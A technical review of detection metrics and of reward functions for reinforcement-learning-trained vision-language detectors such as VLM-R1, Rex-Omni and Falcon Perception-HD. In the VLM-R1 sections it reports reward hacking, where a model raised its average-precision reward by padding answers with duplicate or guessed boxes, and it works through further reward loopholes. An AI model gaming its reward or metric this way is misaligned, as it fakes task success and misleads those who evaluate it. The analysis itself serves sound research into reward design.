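Jena and colleagues call these low-confidence extras hedged predictions. In spatial hedging, a detector gives several slightly shifted versions of the same box. In category hedging, it gives the same box under several category names.

Their example of spatial hedging has four objects. The detector's first three boxes are right and the fourth is wrong, so average precision is 0.75. The detector then adds eight shifted copies of those four boxes. The eighth box in the combined ranking happens to fit the missed object. Precision at that point is 4/8 and the object is a quarter of the total, so average precision rises by 0.125 to 0.875. The same change lowers F1 from 0.75 to 0.50.

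Category hedging works because COCO ranks the detections in each category separately. If a detector labels a car as "car" with high confidence and as "truck" with low confidence, the second label doesn't affect the car ranking and ranks near the bottom for trucks.

According to Jena and colleagues, designers did not set out to exploit this. Most detectors propose many overlapping boxes, then apply non-maximum suppression (NMS), which deletes any box that overlaps too much with a more confident box of the same category. Some newer versions of NMS only lower the overlapping box's confidence, which keeps almost every box. This raises average precision, so it looks like progress.

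Soft-NMS, for example, keeps boxes with a confidence as low as 0.001 by default. Jena and colleagues set the limit ten times higher, and in their comparison the method still added 286 false positives and only five correct detections. With SOLOv2, a model that outlines objects, a faster kind of suppression raised average precision for aeroplanes by one point but tripled the false positives. DETR always makes 100 predictions per image, and it gained two points of mAP when its developers replaced every "background" prediction with the next most likely category, so that it reported 100 objects in every image.

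The clearest result comes from synthetic pictures that each contain ten identical nails. There is only one category, so any hedging must be spatial. SOLOv2 scored 96.9 out of 100 on AP50 but only 0.47 on F1. A user who saw only the AP50 score would expect close to ten outlines per picture.

To measure the two kinds of hedging directly, Jena and colleagues proposed two new quantities. Duplicate confusion links any two predictions of the same category whose IoU reaches a threshold. A chain of links is as strong as the least confident prediction in it, and cᵢⱼ is the strength of the strongest chain between predictions i and j. With τ for confidence,

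duplicate confusion = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ τⱼcᵢⱼ/τᵢ.

They average this over several thresholds. For two copies of a box with confidences 0.9 and 0.3, c is 0.3 and the result is (0.1 + 0.9)/2 = 0.5. For k copies with confidence 1, it is k − 1. The formula doesn't use the reference list, so an empty output gets zero, the best possible score, and two real objects that overlap heavily count as duplicates.

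The second quantity, naming error, is the number of matched predictions with the wrong label divided by the number of reference objects. Each prediction matches the reference object it overlaps most, regardless of label, provided the IoU is at least 0.5.

These are some COCO results for models that share the same image-processing network. The last row is SOLOv2 with the cleanup step that Jena and colleagues designed.

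| Detector | Average precision | F1 | Duplicate confusion | Naming error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 38.6 | 41.7 | 62.6 | 0.56 |
| SOLOv2 | 39.0 | 21.6 | 63.1 | 1.05 |
| QueryInst | 41.0 | 19.9 | 10.9 | 2.64 |
| SOLOv2 with the new cleanup | 37.4 | 45.9 | 1.9 | 0.57 |

The evidence on category hedging seems solid, because QueryInst has the best average precision but the worst F1 and more than two wrong labels per real object. Duplicate confusion is harder to interpret. Jena and colleagues describe Mask R-CNN as having relatively little spatial hedging and QueryInst as prone to it, yet Mask R-CNN is almost six times worse by their own measure.

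The cleanup step first predicts a map that gives each pixel a category. It then goes through the outlines in order and keeps one only if enough of its pixels have the outline's category in the map and aren't already part of an outline it kept. This works against both kinds of hedging. A second copy of a kept outline is dropped because its pixels are already taken, and a second outline that labels a dog "sheep" is dropped because the map has few sheep pixels there.

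Jena and colleagues call the drop in average precision slight. But with a smaller network it was 2.9 points, while the five other detectors they tested at that size were all within 0.4 points of each other. A team choosing a model by average precision would therefore have rejected the version that doubled F1.

### LRP and sortedAP

Oksuz and colleagues proposed a score called localisation recall precision (LRP), for which lower is better. Each false positive and each missed object adds 1 to a total. Each match adds (1 − IoU)/(1 − t), where t is the IoU threshold, so a box that barely qualifies adds almost as much as a false positive. LRP is this total divided by the combined number of matches, false positives and misses.

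When a detector gives each box a confidence, its list can be cut off at any confidence level. Optimal LRP is the lowest LRP that any such cutoff gives. In the two-object example with 100 duplicates, the best cutoff comes right after the second box, and optimal LRP is zero. When the second object is found only at rank 52, the best cutoff comes after the first box, so the later detection doesn't improve the score. Optimal LRP therefore doesn't punish a long tail, but it gives a designer no reason to add one. The best cutoff can also be used when the detector is deployed.

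*SortedAP* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a different score, also called average precision, which divides the number of matches by the total number of matches, false positives and misses. This score ignores confidence, so it penalizes a low-confidence false positive as much as any other. It equals F1/(2 − F1), so it ranks any two outputs in the same order as F1 does.

SortedAP is computed by running the Hungarian algorithm once with a threshold close to zero, then gradually raising the threshold to 1. Each time the threshold passes the IoU of a pair, that pair becomes a miss and a false positive, and the score drops. SortedAP is the area under the curve of score against threshold. It reflects small changes in fit that don't show up at fixed thresholds. In one example, when every IoU falls by 0.08, an average over thresholds 0.1 apart stays at 0.378, while sortedAP drops from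 0.426 to 0.384.

The following table gives the scores for the two-object example, on the assumption that correct boxes fit perfectly.

| Output | Average precision | F1 | Optimal LRP (lower is better) | SortedAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both objects found | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Both found, then 100 duplicates | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.02 |
| One object found | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One found, then 50 errors, then the other | 0.52 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.04 |

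There is still a good case for average precision when the confidence scores are meaningful. Even Jena and colleagues say that a confident mistake should be penalized more than a hesitant one, and F1 treats the two the same. Users also need different cutoffs. Someone checking scans for tumours might want to go far down the list, while a robot may have to act on the first few boxes. Average precision covers all of these cutoffs, and a user who doesn't want the low-confidence boxes can ignore them.

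That argument depends on the boxes being ranked by confidence, so that a user can cut off the tail. Vision-language models typically write their boxes as text, with no confidence attached. If a program treats all the boxes as equally certain, the user can't tell which ones to drop, and errors that would be harmless at the bottom of a ranking count like any others.

### VLM-R1 used average precision as a reward

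The *VLM-R1* project trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small vision-language model, to detect objects from written descriptions. Each prompt listed several descriptions, and the model had to return a labelled box for every matching object, or "None". The training data came from the Description Detection Dataset, which uses descriptions such as "person wearing a hat on a tennis court". For each image, the team added one to three descriptions from other training examples to teach the model that some requested objects would be absent.

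Om AI Lab trained the model using GRPO with eight answers per prompt, and switched off the KL penalty that usually discourages drift from the original model. The reward for each answer was its average precision on that one image, plus a point for following the output format. The lab explains that the program gave every box a confidence of 1.0 and ran the standard COCO calculation.

The team compared three versions of the reward: AP50, mAP, and mAP multiplied by a length factor of min(1, m/n), where n and m count the boxes of all categories in the image. The table also includes the original model and one trained only by supervised fine-tuning. The first three columns show results on COCO photographs, excluding categories with more than ten boxes. The last column shows results on the OVDEval benchmark, which uses deliberately misleading descriptions and removes overlapping duplicates before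 computing average precision.

| Training | mAP | Precision | Recall | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 18.5 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 26.5 |
| GRPO on AP50 | 11.4 | 45.3 | 31.9 | 21.5 |
| GRPO on mAP | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| GRPO on mAP × length factor | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.0 |

Training with mAP as the reward lowered the model's mAP. Precision also fell by ten points and recall fell slightly, so the extra boxes did not find more objects. The model did learn, since Om AI Lab reports that it quickly reached high scores on the AP50 reward.

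Without the KL penalty, the model learned to write much longer answers during training on AP50. Hugging Face's *Trials, Errors, and Breakthroughs* (2025), a post on the same series of experiments, reports that answers in an earlier run with the mAP reward averaged 241 tokens, against 140 for the original model and 192 after supervised fine-tuning. These averages exclude answers of 3,000 tokens or more, which numbered 534, 281 and 238 respectively.

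*VLM-R1* gives an example of an answer that received a high reward even though it listed many boxes at identical coordinates, some right and some wrong. The paper describes this as reward hacking, meaning that the model raised its reward without doing the task better.

### Two flaws in the same reward

*VLM-R1* attributes this to descriptions of objects that are absent from the image. COCO's program leaves out any category that has no reference objects. This hardly matters on the whole benchmark, because each category appears in some of the thousands of images. But the reward was calculated one image at a time, so a box for an absent description was ignored.

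Suppose the model thinks a description has a 5% chance of being present. Drawing a box for it doesn't lower the reward if the object is absent, and may raise the reward if it is present. Guessing therefore increases the expected reward, and would do so even at 0.5%, so the best policy is to draw something for every description in the prompt. In the benchmark, where the prompt names all 80 COCO categories for every image, this policy produces many false positives.

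The other flaw is that errors listed after the last correct box don't lower the score, which would be true even if every object described in the prompt were present. Equal confidences might seem to remove this flaw, since they leave nothing to rank by. Oksuz and colleagues note that an output without confidences gives a single point on the precision-recall curve, so average precision becomes precision times recall. By that formula, the answer with two correct boxes and 100 duplicates would score 0.02, and an extra box would raise the expected score only if its chance of being correct exceeded roughly half the current precision.

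When boxes have equal confidence, however, COCO's program ranks them in the order the model wrote them, so position in the text replaces confidence. The same answer scores 1.0 if the two right boxes come first. A model trained on this reward can put its best box first and then add further attempts without lowering its score.

The ordering also helps explain how a model could do well on the reward and badly on the benchmark. When the program pools many images with equal confidences, it puts all the boxes from each image ahead of those from the next. A duplicate in an early image therefore ranks above the correct boxes in every later one. Suppose each of 100 images contains one dog, and the model draws the right box twice each time. Its reward is 1.0 on every image, but its average precision over the 100 images together is about 0.52.

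*VLM-R1* does not test the two flaws separately. An experiment could do so by counting boxes for absent descriptions as errors, or by leaving absent descriptions out of the prompts. The evidence suggests that both flaws mattered. Training prompts contained at most three absent descriptions, so one box for each could not have made the answers very long. The repeated coordinates also suggest duplication, although some may be the same box under different descriptions, which can be correct. In one of the team's examples, a person playing tennis in a hat fits two descriptions.

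Exact copies of a box under the same description earn nothing, so the reward could not have favoured them directly, but it did not discourage them either. The original model already tended to run on, with 281 answers of 3,000 tokens or more. Om AI Lab found that redundant boxes were most common when the KL penalty was off. Slightly shifted copies sometimes increase the reward, and reinforcing answers that contain them could have increased repetition in general.

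GRPO itself does not cause repetition. In *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (2025), the model repeated itself far less after GRPO than after supervised fine-tuning.

### What the length factor fixed

Like the scores that divide by the longer list, the length factor doesn't lower the reward until the model's list is longer than the reference list. It then multiplies the reward by m/n. Two right boxes followed by 100 duplicates now get a reward of 2/102, or about 0.02, instead of 1.0. The factor reduces both flaws because it counts every box, including those for absent descriptions.

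Once the list has as many boxes as there are reference objects, the combined reward is very strict about adding more. For a single category with five reference objects, a list of five boxes with the first four right gets a reward of 0.80. If a sixth box is right, average precision rises to 0.97, but the factor of 5/6 lowers the reward to 0.81. If the sixth box is wrong, the reward drops to 0.67. Adding it therefore raises the expected reward only if it has more than a 96% chance of being right, compared with 40% under F1. The combined reward penalizes the extra length twice, because average precision already gives less credit to a late box.

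With this reward, mAP on COCO rose to 21.1, and precision and recall each rose by more than ten points. The size of the precision gain is less certain, because the paper's table shows a rise from 56.1 to 67.3, while Om AI Lab's own post gives 50.9 to 57.6 for the same comparison.

The trained model also began to state which requested objects were in the picture before drawing any boxes. Given a tennis scene and a prompt that included a swan and an apple, it wrote that only the tennis-related descriptions applied, then gave three boxes. This check does little for the score when boxes for absent objects carry no penalty, but helps a good deal when the scoring rule counts them toward the list's length.

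*VLM-R1* warns that the length factor can make a model too cautious and slightly reduce recall. In its own results, recall still rose, but by less than precision. The team also trained two larger models, whose recall rose from 33.4 to 41.2 and from 47.6 to 48.7, while their precision rose by almost 20 and 17 points respectively.

According to the Hugging Face post, in a separate experiment with a penalty for repeated patterns in the list of boxes, recall fell from 59.1 to 58.0 and mAP from 29.3 to 28.8, while precision barely changed. Those runs used different training data and a reward based on greedy matching by IoU, which penalized false boxes directly. That reward alone had reached an mAP of 27.5, against 27.4 for plain average precision, so penalizing false boxes does not always make much difference. A bonus for short correct answers accounted for most of the later improvement.

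The choice of training images also mattered. A model trained on COCO photographs, apparently with the same length factor, scored an mAP of 12.6, below the original model's 14.2.

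## Two box-drawing models trained to stop repeating themselves

VLM-R1 drew too many boxes because its reward did not penalize extra ones. But models that write boxes one after another often repeat boxes even before reinforcement learning, and later teams used a reward to reduce this repetition. Rex-Omni came out in October 2025 from the International Digital Economy Academy (IDEA), and Falcon Perception-HD in August 2026 from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi. Both almost stopped repeating boxes, although their rewards match boxes to objects differently.

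### Why supervised fine-tuning leaves repetition

Rex-Omni writes each box as four tokens, which give its left, top, right and bottom edges on a scale from 0 to 999. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns by teacher forcing, which means it predicts each token of the reference list from the correct tokens before it. It never has to continue a list that contains its own mistakes, and it only learns to stop after a complete list without repeats. If it later repeats a box in its own list, it is in a situation its training did not cover. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction*, the paper on Rex-Omni, attributes both repeated boxes and missed objects to this gap in training.

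Rex-Omni lists boxes from left to right, which may make repetition worse. In a crowd, the next correct box can have almost the same coordinates as the last one, so an exact copy is close to a plausible next box.

The training loss also ignores how far a wrong coordinate is from the correct one, so it treats 32 in place of 33 as simply a wrong token. If the model writes 0, 0, 100, 999 for a box at 0, 0, 100, 100, only one token in four is wrong, but the box is about ten times as tall as it should be and its IoU is about 0.1.

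Some researchers dispute the teacher-forcing explanation. *Tuning computer vision models with task rewards* mentions that, for text generators, some blame the mismatch between training and use, while others blame poor generalisation. Repetition is common among models trained this way. On the crowded images in its own benchmark, the TII team measured a redundancy rate of 28.5% for LocateAnything-3B and over 30% for Moondream3 and Qwen3.5.

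### Removing the copies afterwards

The usual remedy is non-maximum suppression, which deletes any box whose IoU with a more confident box of the same category exceeds a limit, typically 0.5. The limit is a compromise between removing duplicates and keeping objects that overlap. If two people stand one behind the other, and their boxes are the same size but offset by a quarter of their width, the IoU is 0.75/1.25 = 0.60, so a limit of 0.5 deletes one person's box. A limit of 0.7 keeps both boxes, but it also keeps a duplicate with an IoU of 0.65. No limit can recover objects that the model missed because it generated duplicates instead.

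DETR's training uses the Hungarian algorithm to match each object to just one of the model's 100 predictions, and teaches the rest to output "background". Such models rarely repeat themselves, but their number of predictions is fixed. SAM 3, a segmentation model of this type, can return at most 200 objects. Models that write a list have no such limit, but Pix2Seq, an early one, tended to end its lists too soon. Its developers blocked the token that ends the list and added fake boxes to the training data, which taught the model to label surplus boxes as noise.

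### The 2023 reward that charged only for duplicates

*Tuning computer vision models with task rewards*, a paper from Google, used a reward instead of these workarounds. It first trained a model to imitate reference lists, then applied REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of GRPO. For each image the model wrote two lists, and training made the first one more likely if it scored higher than the second and less likely if it scored lower.

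The recall reward was the number of objects found, minus 0.3 for each box on an object that already had a match. A box that matched nothing did not change the reward. If a box has probability p of finding a new object and probability d of duplicating an old one, drawing it raises the expected reward when p > 0.3d. A guess in an apparently empty corner is very unlikely to be a duplicate, so drawing it raises the expected reward even if p is tiny.

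The output had room for 600 tokens, and each box took six (four coordinates, a label and a confidence), so the model could list at most 100 boxes. The best policy under this reward would fill the whole list with 100 guesses in different places. The benchmark also counts 100 boxes per image. Average recall rose from 54.4% to 68.4%. Average recall does not measure how many of the added boxes were wrong, though this may matter little for retrieval, the team's intended use.

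A refined version of the recall reward also raised mAP from 39.2 to 54.3. For this result, the team trained the model to predict each box's IoU and used the prediction as the box's confidence. Bad guesses could then rank last, where they hardly affect average precision. VLM-R1's boxes had no real confidences, so its bad guesses could not be ranked low in this way.

For panoptic segmentation, the team set the reward to the total IoU of the matches minus 0.3 for every unmatched segment, regardless of its location. The standard score for the task rose from 43.1 to 46.1. The team warned that a model may exploit weaknesses in a reward, but in their own runs the rewards and the benchmark scores rose together.

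### Rex-Omni: each object takes its best box

IDEA fine-tuned Rex-Omni on 22 million examples and then applied GRPO to 66,000 of them, with eight outputs per prompt. The program computes the reward for a list of boxes in three steps:

1. For each reference box, find the predicted box with the highest IoU.
2. If that box has the right label, credit the object with the IoU. Otherwise credit it with 0.
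3. Add up the credits to get S. Recall is S/m, precision is S/n, and the reward is their F1, 2S/(n + m).

So this is soft F1 with a different matching rule. Objects choose boxes, as in best-match scoring, but boxes do not choose objects, so a copy cannot earn any credit of its own and lowers the reward by F/(n + m + 1), exactly as under Hungarian matching. With one object and one perfect box, the first copy takes the reward from 1 to 0.67. (A diagram in the conference version of *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* gives an output with duplicates a reward of 0.01. For a single object, that would take about 200 boxes.)

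The program picks the best-fitting box before it checks the label, so it is risky for a model to hedge by drawing boxes with different labels around the same object. If a box labelled "dog" fits a dog at 0.8 and another labelled "wolf" fits it at 0.9, the program picks the "wolf" box and the model earns nothing for that dog.

To see how much repetition remained, the team deleted repeated boxes from the model's outputs and rescored the outputs. The table gives F1 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. LVIS contains everyday photographs with 1,203 object categories, and VisDrone contains aerial traffic pictures with many small objects.

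| Benchmark | Stage | Repeats deleted | F1 before deletion | F1 after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Supervised fine-tuning | 1.23% | 68.2 | 70.1 |
| COCO | Reinforcement learning | 0.08% | 72.0 | 72.6 |
| LVIS | Supervised fine-tuning | 1.38% | 60.3 | 61.3 |
| LVIS | Reinforcement learning | 0.06% | 64.3 | 64.7 |
| VisDrone | Supervised fine-tuning | 15.3% | 55.6 | 62.3 |
| VisDrone | Reinforcement learning | 0.1% | 61.6 | 62.1 |

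On VisDrone, deleting the repeated boxes raised F1 as much as reinforcement learning did. On COCO, it closed about a third of the F1 gap between the two stages, and on LVIS about a sixth, so most of the improvement on those two datasets must have come from something other than removing repeats.

The team counted an output as repetitive only if the same value occurred at least ten times in a row and the list had more than twice as many boxes as the reference. This excluded a box drawn nine times, as well as a series of slightly shifted copies, which the paper calls a typical error. The test also needs the reference list, so a user could not clean up the outputs this way. The figures therefore show that the long runs disappeared, but not how many ordinary duplicates there were.

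The object counts suggest a broader change. When the model was given an example box and had to find all the similar objects, its average counting error fell from 11.7 to 4.5 objects on COCO. On Dense200, IDEA's collection of 200 crowded pictures with an average of 91 boxes each, the error fell from 50.9 to 20.1.

Reinforcement learning hardly made the boxes themselves more accurate. On the COCO images where both versions had drawn the right number of well-placed boxes, F1 averaged over IoU thresholds was 63.0 before this training and 63.5 after.

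### One box for many objects

Rex-Omni's rule has a weakness unrelated to copies, because one box can be the best match for many objects and each object adds its IoU to S.

Suppose 20 equal objects fill a picture edge to edge and the model draws one box around all of them. The box has an IoU of 0.05 with each object, so S is 20 × 0.05 = 1. Precision is then 1, recall is 0.05 and F1 is 2/21, about 0.095. Under one-to-one matching, the box could count for only one object, and F1 would be 0.1/21, about 0.005.

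A smaller group box can increase the reward more. Suppose the model has drawn perfect boxes for 16 of the 20 objects, and the other four are equal-sized and together fill a rectangle. A single box around those four has an IoU of 0.25 with each, so it adds 1 to S, as much as a perfect box on a new object, and raises the reward from 0.89 to 0.92. With one-to-one matching, the same box would add only 0.25 and lower the reward to 0.88.

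Precision can exceed 1 if the reference boxes overlap. For example, suppose two people's boxes have an IoU of 0.6 with each other. If the model draws both boxes perfectly, the reward is 1. If it draws only the first, that box is also the best match for the second person, so S is 1.6. Precision is then 1.6, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 1.07, so the model scores higher for leaving out a box than for drawing both perfectly.

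This does not depend on the number of other objects. Starting from a perfect list of m boxes, suppose the model leaves out one box that has an IoU of x with a neighbour. The reward becomes

2(m − 1 + x)/(2m − 1),

which exceeds 1 whenever x is above 0.5. In such cases the reward encourages the policy to make the same mistake as non-maximum suppression with a limit of 0.5, which deletes real objects that overlap heavily. Objects of the same kind probably seldom overlap that much in ordinary photographs, but crowds and stacked goods are different.

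### Why the huge boxes became rarer anyway

Before reinforcement learning, Rex-Omni often answered a crowded picture with a single box around everything. After supervised fine-tuning, its output for 41 of the 200 pictures in Dense200 (20.5%) was one box covering over 95% of the image. After reinforcement learning, this fell to 7 pictures (3.5%).

Removing those pictures from the evaluation raised F1 from 59.1 to 74.6 for the first version and from 78.4 to 81.8 for the second. Huge boxes account for a large part of the 19-point gap, but the comparison favors the first version because it leaves out 41 pictures that the first version handled badly and only seven that the second did.

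Training reduced the huge boxes even though the formula scores them too high, because GRPO only compares outputs for the same picture. With 91 objects that do not overlap, one box around everything scores at most 2/92, or about 0.02. An ordinary list from the fine-tuned model might score 0.5. If seven of the eight outputs score 0.5 and the eighth is a huge box, the huge box's advantage is −2.65. One-to-one matching would cut its reward to almost nothing, but its advantage would still be −2.65, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the difference.

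The excess reward for a huge box would matter for a weaker policy. In the picture with 20 objects, the huge box scores 0.095, while a list with one good box at an IoU of 0.8 scores 1.6/21, or 0.076. A list with two such boxes scores 0.145. So a model would learn to draw huge boxes if it could find only one object per picture, and to avoid them if it could find two or more. Rex-Omni had already learned from 22 million examples, so its groups probably contained plenty of lists with at least two good boxes.

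The count of huge boxes does not include the group boxes from the example above, which each cover a few objects. Group boxes are closer in value to a correct answer, so training may have done less to remove them.

### Falcon Perception-HD: a fixed price for every unmatched box

TII's model has 0.6 billion parameters, a fifth as many as Rex-Omni. For each object it outputs the centre, then the size, then a mask. Its reward function pairs predictions with reference objects by Hungarian matching on IoU, then keeps only pairs with an IoU above 0.5. The reward is −(misses + 0.3 × false positives), so adding a guess raises the expected reward if its chance of being right is above 23%.

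This is close to the 2023 rewards. The number of misses is m minus the number of matches, so the reward equals

matches − 0.3 × unmatched boxes − m.

All outputs for a picture share the same m, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The remaining reward is the 2023 recall reward, except that the 0.3 penalty applies to every unmatched box instead of only to duplicates.

The original Falcon Perception needed two clean-up steps: dropping any object whose centre lay too close to an earlier one, and non-maximum suppression. The TII team defined redundancy as the share of masks that non-maximum suppression would remove at a limit of 0.5. This measure is much broader than IDEA's because it counts even a single extra copy. On SACO, a set of segmentation tests that includes prompts for absent objects, redundancy without the first clean-up step was 36.2% for the original model and 2.1%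 after reinforcement learning. When the team switched off both steps, F1 on prompts whose object was present dropped from 62.2 to 50.7 for the original model, but only from 63.9 to 63.5 for the new one.

With the clean-up switched on both before and after training, F1 on the crowded part of PBench, TII's own benchmark, rose from 72.3 to 80.5. Fewer duplicates cannot explain the whole gain, because the clean-up had already removed most of them from the original model's output. The original model also missed objects and stopped too early. Across PBench, the gain was 1.5 points for pictures with up to two objects and 21.5 points for those with more than 300.

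Several of the eight outputs for a picture were often much better than the model's usual one. For the original model, picking the best of eight outputs raised F1 on the crowded pictures from 72.1 to 79.0, close to the trained model's score with a single output. IDEA found something similar on COCO, where the best of eight from the fine-tuned model scored 72.6 and the model after reinforcement learning scored 72.0. In both cases the model could already write a good list, and training with the reward made it do so more reliably.

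### The same data without the reward

The TII team trained on about 2,500 crowded images with human-corrected annotations and on 11,000 difficult descriptions. They chose descriptions for which the model's usual answer was wrong but at least one of its sampled answers was right. Such data might improve a model under any training method, so the team also fine-tuned the original model on it without a reward.

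These are the results on PBench. Redundancy is measured without the centre check, and the last three columns are for the crowded pictures.

| Training | Redundancy | F1 with clean-up | F1 without clean-up | Masks per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 35.1% | 71.9 | 64.9 | 182 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the new data | 46.4% | 77.3 | 62.5 | 248 |
| Reinforcement learning on the new data | 3.2% | 80.5 | 78.8 | 156 |
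| Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 5.1% | 80.9 | 80.4 | 165 |

With clean-up, supervised fine-tuning alone gave almost two thirds of the improvement in F1. The new data helped the model find objects but also made the repetition worse, perhaps because the model learned to write longer lists without learning to avoid copies. Only reinforcement learning reduced the repetition, and it did so from either starting point. Reinforcement learning also ran for longer, with nearly three passes through the data (600 steps of 64 prompts) compared with one for fine-tuning. But more fine-tuning seems unlikely to have removed the repetition, since the first pass increased it.

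The extra copies also took time to write. The fine-tuned model needed 56 seconds for a crowded image, and the one trained with the reward needed 34.

The team repeated the experiment with a small Pix2Seq-type model, trained from scratch. After imitation alone, the model never ended its lists. On VisDrone its F1 was 21.2, or 44.3 after non-maximum suppression. After 500 steps of reinforcement learning, F1 was 60.6 without suppression and 60.8 with it. The pattern was the same on COCO. This is good evidence that the method does not depend on Falcon's design, and that training with the reward can do more than delete copies.

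### Other rewards did no better

*Falcon Perception-HD* reports that neither an F1 reward nor the 2023 panoptic reward consistently improved on the simple count. In a direct comparison, the count and panoptic rewards both gave an average F1 of 58.7 on PBench, and gave 80.9 and 80.2 respectively on the crowded pictures. After GRPO's subtraction, the two formulas differ only in whether a match counts as 1 or as its IoU.

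F1 should differ more, because at a score of 0.8 a guess needs a 40% chance of being right to be worth including, instead of 23%. If the switch changed little, the model may have had few boxes whose chance of being right fell between those two figures. The size of the false-positive penalty did have some effect, as the team found that penalties above 0.3 worked less well.

The way GRPO spreads an output's advantage over its tokens also affects list length. The standard version divides by the output's own length, so each token in a long list has less influence on training than a token in a short one. A complete list for a crowded picture can exceed 30,000 tokens, ten times as many as a list that stops early. The team divided by a constant instead. In a separate comparison on pictures with more than 300 objects, F1 rose from 55.9 before training to 61.2 with the standard version and 69.8 with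 the constant. But the standard version was slightly to moderately better on pictures with 50 to 300 objects.

### The model that found objects everywhere

Falcon Perception writes a marker for "object found" or "no object found" before it lists any objects. The TII team scored these decisions against the correct answers using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), scaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

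The team ran reinforcement learning only on pictures that contained the requested object. In their first version, MCC on SACO fell from 59.6 to 38.8 because the model wrote "object found" far too often. But F1 on prompts with the object present rose from 62.2 to 66.0, and the benchmark's macro-averaged F1 rose from 67.0 to 73.3, so anyone choosing a model by F1 would have picked this version.

The reward formula would have penalized boxes drawn for absent objects. With no object to miss, an empty list scores 0, and each box subtracts 0.3. But training included no prompts that asked for absent objects, so this penalty never applied. VLM-R1's prompts did include absent objects, but its score ignored boxes drawn for them.

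The team fixed the problem by blocking the training signal for the two markers. MCC then rose to 62.2, and F1 on prompts where the object was present still improved to 63.9.

The explanation given for the original failure is that every training output contained "object found", so training kept reinforcing it. This seems incomplete. The marker comes straight after the prompt, so its probability is the same for all eight outputs in a group, and the advantages of those outputs add up to zero. If all eight contain the marker, the updates to its probability cancel. Training would reinforce "object found" if some outputs had said "no object found", since those would have missed every object and scored worst in their group.

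The team left out prompts for absent objects because they believed reinforcement learning could not improve a yes-or-no decision. In principle it can, as long as the model sometimes gives different answers to the same prompt. According to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi’s TII launches Falcon AI models that see and read*, early tests of reinforcement learning on this weakness in the base model produced an 8-point improvement.

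### Did Hungarian matching make the difference?

*Falcon Perception-HD* argues that its reward removes the need for non-maximum suppression because one-to-one matching counts every duplicate as a false positive. It says Rex-Omni's rule only reduces duplicates. In support, it cites box F1 scores on the crowded part of PBench of 73.9 for Falcon Perception-HD and 37.4 for Rex-Omni.

Most of that gap existed before reinforcement learning. The original Falcon Perception scored 67.9 on the same test, so the reward can account for at most 6 of the 36.5 points. The models also differ in size, design and training data, and PBench comes from the same institute as Falcon. On IDEA's Dense200, Falcon Perception-HD scored 78.1 and Rex-Omni scored 78.4. Training with a reward added 6.1 points to Falcon's score on that test and 18.2 to Rex-Omni's.

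The published figures also don't show which model repeats itself less, because the TII team's table has no redundancy figure for Rex-Omni and IDEA's own figures count only long runs.

Both formulas penalize duplicates, so they do not support the argument about duplicates either. At a score of 0.8, the penalty for a copy is two thirds of the reward for a perfect new box under Rex-Omni's rule, but only 0.3 of it under Falcon's. At low scores, Falcon's penalty is larger.

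Falcon's rule is stricter about second attempts at the same object because of its threshold. Once a box has an IoU above 0.5, a better-fitting copy gets no credit. Under Rex-Omni's rule, the copy gets credit for the improvement in IoU, and adding it raises the score if that improvement is more than half the current score.

One-to-one matching matters when a single box covers several objects. This table, derived from the two formulas, shows how each change affects the reward.

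| Change to the list | Rex-Omni | Falcon Perception-HD |
|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy of a matched box | Loses F/(n + m + 1) | Loses 0.3 |
| Add a box that overlaps nothing | Loses F/(n + m + 1) | Loses 0.3 |
| Add one box around several missed objects that fill it | Gains as much as a perfect box on one new object | Loses 0.3 |
| Leave out an object from a perfect list when its box has an IoU above 0.5 with another | Gains | Loses 1 |

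Hungarian matching is thus the safer choice for crowded scenes, mainly because it gives no credit for merged or missing boxes. Neither team trained the same model under both rules, so their results don't show how much this matters in practice. *SDR* (2026) does compare several matching rules as GRPO rewards, but for radiology reports.

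## How rewards that share Hungarian matching treat extra items

Hungarian matching pairs predicted boxes with reference boxes, but each reward has its own rule for boxes that have no partner or whose partner is far away in the image. Falcon Perception-HD subtracts a fixed amount in both cases. Other rewards from 2025 and 2026 use the same matching but ignore some of these boxes, and a few increase when the model adds one.

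An example makes the rewards comparable. A square picture, 1,000 pixels wide, has a dog in three of its corners, and each reference box is a square 100 pixels wide. The model has drawn two of the boxes perfectly and missed the dog at the bottom right. It can stop there, or it can add one of the following:

- a copy of its box at the bottom left
- one junk box of the same size in the middle of the picture, where there is no dog
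- five junk boxes, with the one in the middle closest to the missed dog

None of these additions matches another reference item. Soft F1 drops from 0.80 to 0.67 with the copy or the single junk box, and to 0.40 with five junk boxes.

### The published formulas

Two of the rewards divide by the longer list. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VisionReasoner*, trained a vision-language model to detect, segment and count objects after reasoning in words. Their program puts every possible pair of a prediction and a reference item through three pass-or-fail tests. The IoU must be above 0.5, the distance between the boxes' coordinates must be below 10 pixels, and the distance between their centre points must be below 30 pixels. Hungarian matching finds the pairing that passes the most tests, and the reward is

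tests passed / max(n, m).

Li, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Counting Symbols on Technical Drawings*, trained a model to count things like doors on floor plans and capacitors in circuit diagrams. Where reference boxes exist, the model gives a total and one box per symbol. The box reward is S/max(n, m), where S is the summed IoU of the matched pairs, but it is zero if the number of boxes differs from the stated total. The count reward is 1 for the right total and ½(1 − error/m) for a wrong one, with a minimum of zero. The main reward is the average of the two. Smaller terms compare the total with a recount on four enlarged quarters of the drawing and penalize long answers.

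Two other rewards divide by the length of the reference list alone. Chen, Xiong and Yanai (2025), in *HOI-R1*, trained models to find people and the objects they interact with. Each prediction has a box for the person, a box for the object, the object's name and one or more verbs. The similarity of a pair is the average of its person-box and object-box IoUs, and the overlap term is S/m. Separate terms for the format and the labels divide by the length of the longer list.

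Deria, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MedMO*, trained a model for medical images with the reward

(Q − a × missed − b × false)/m,

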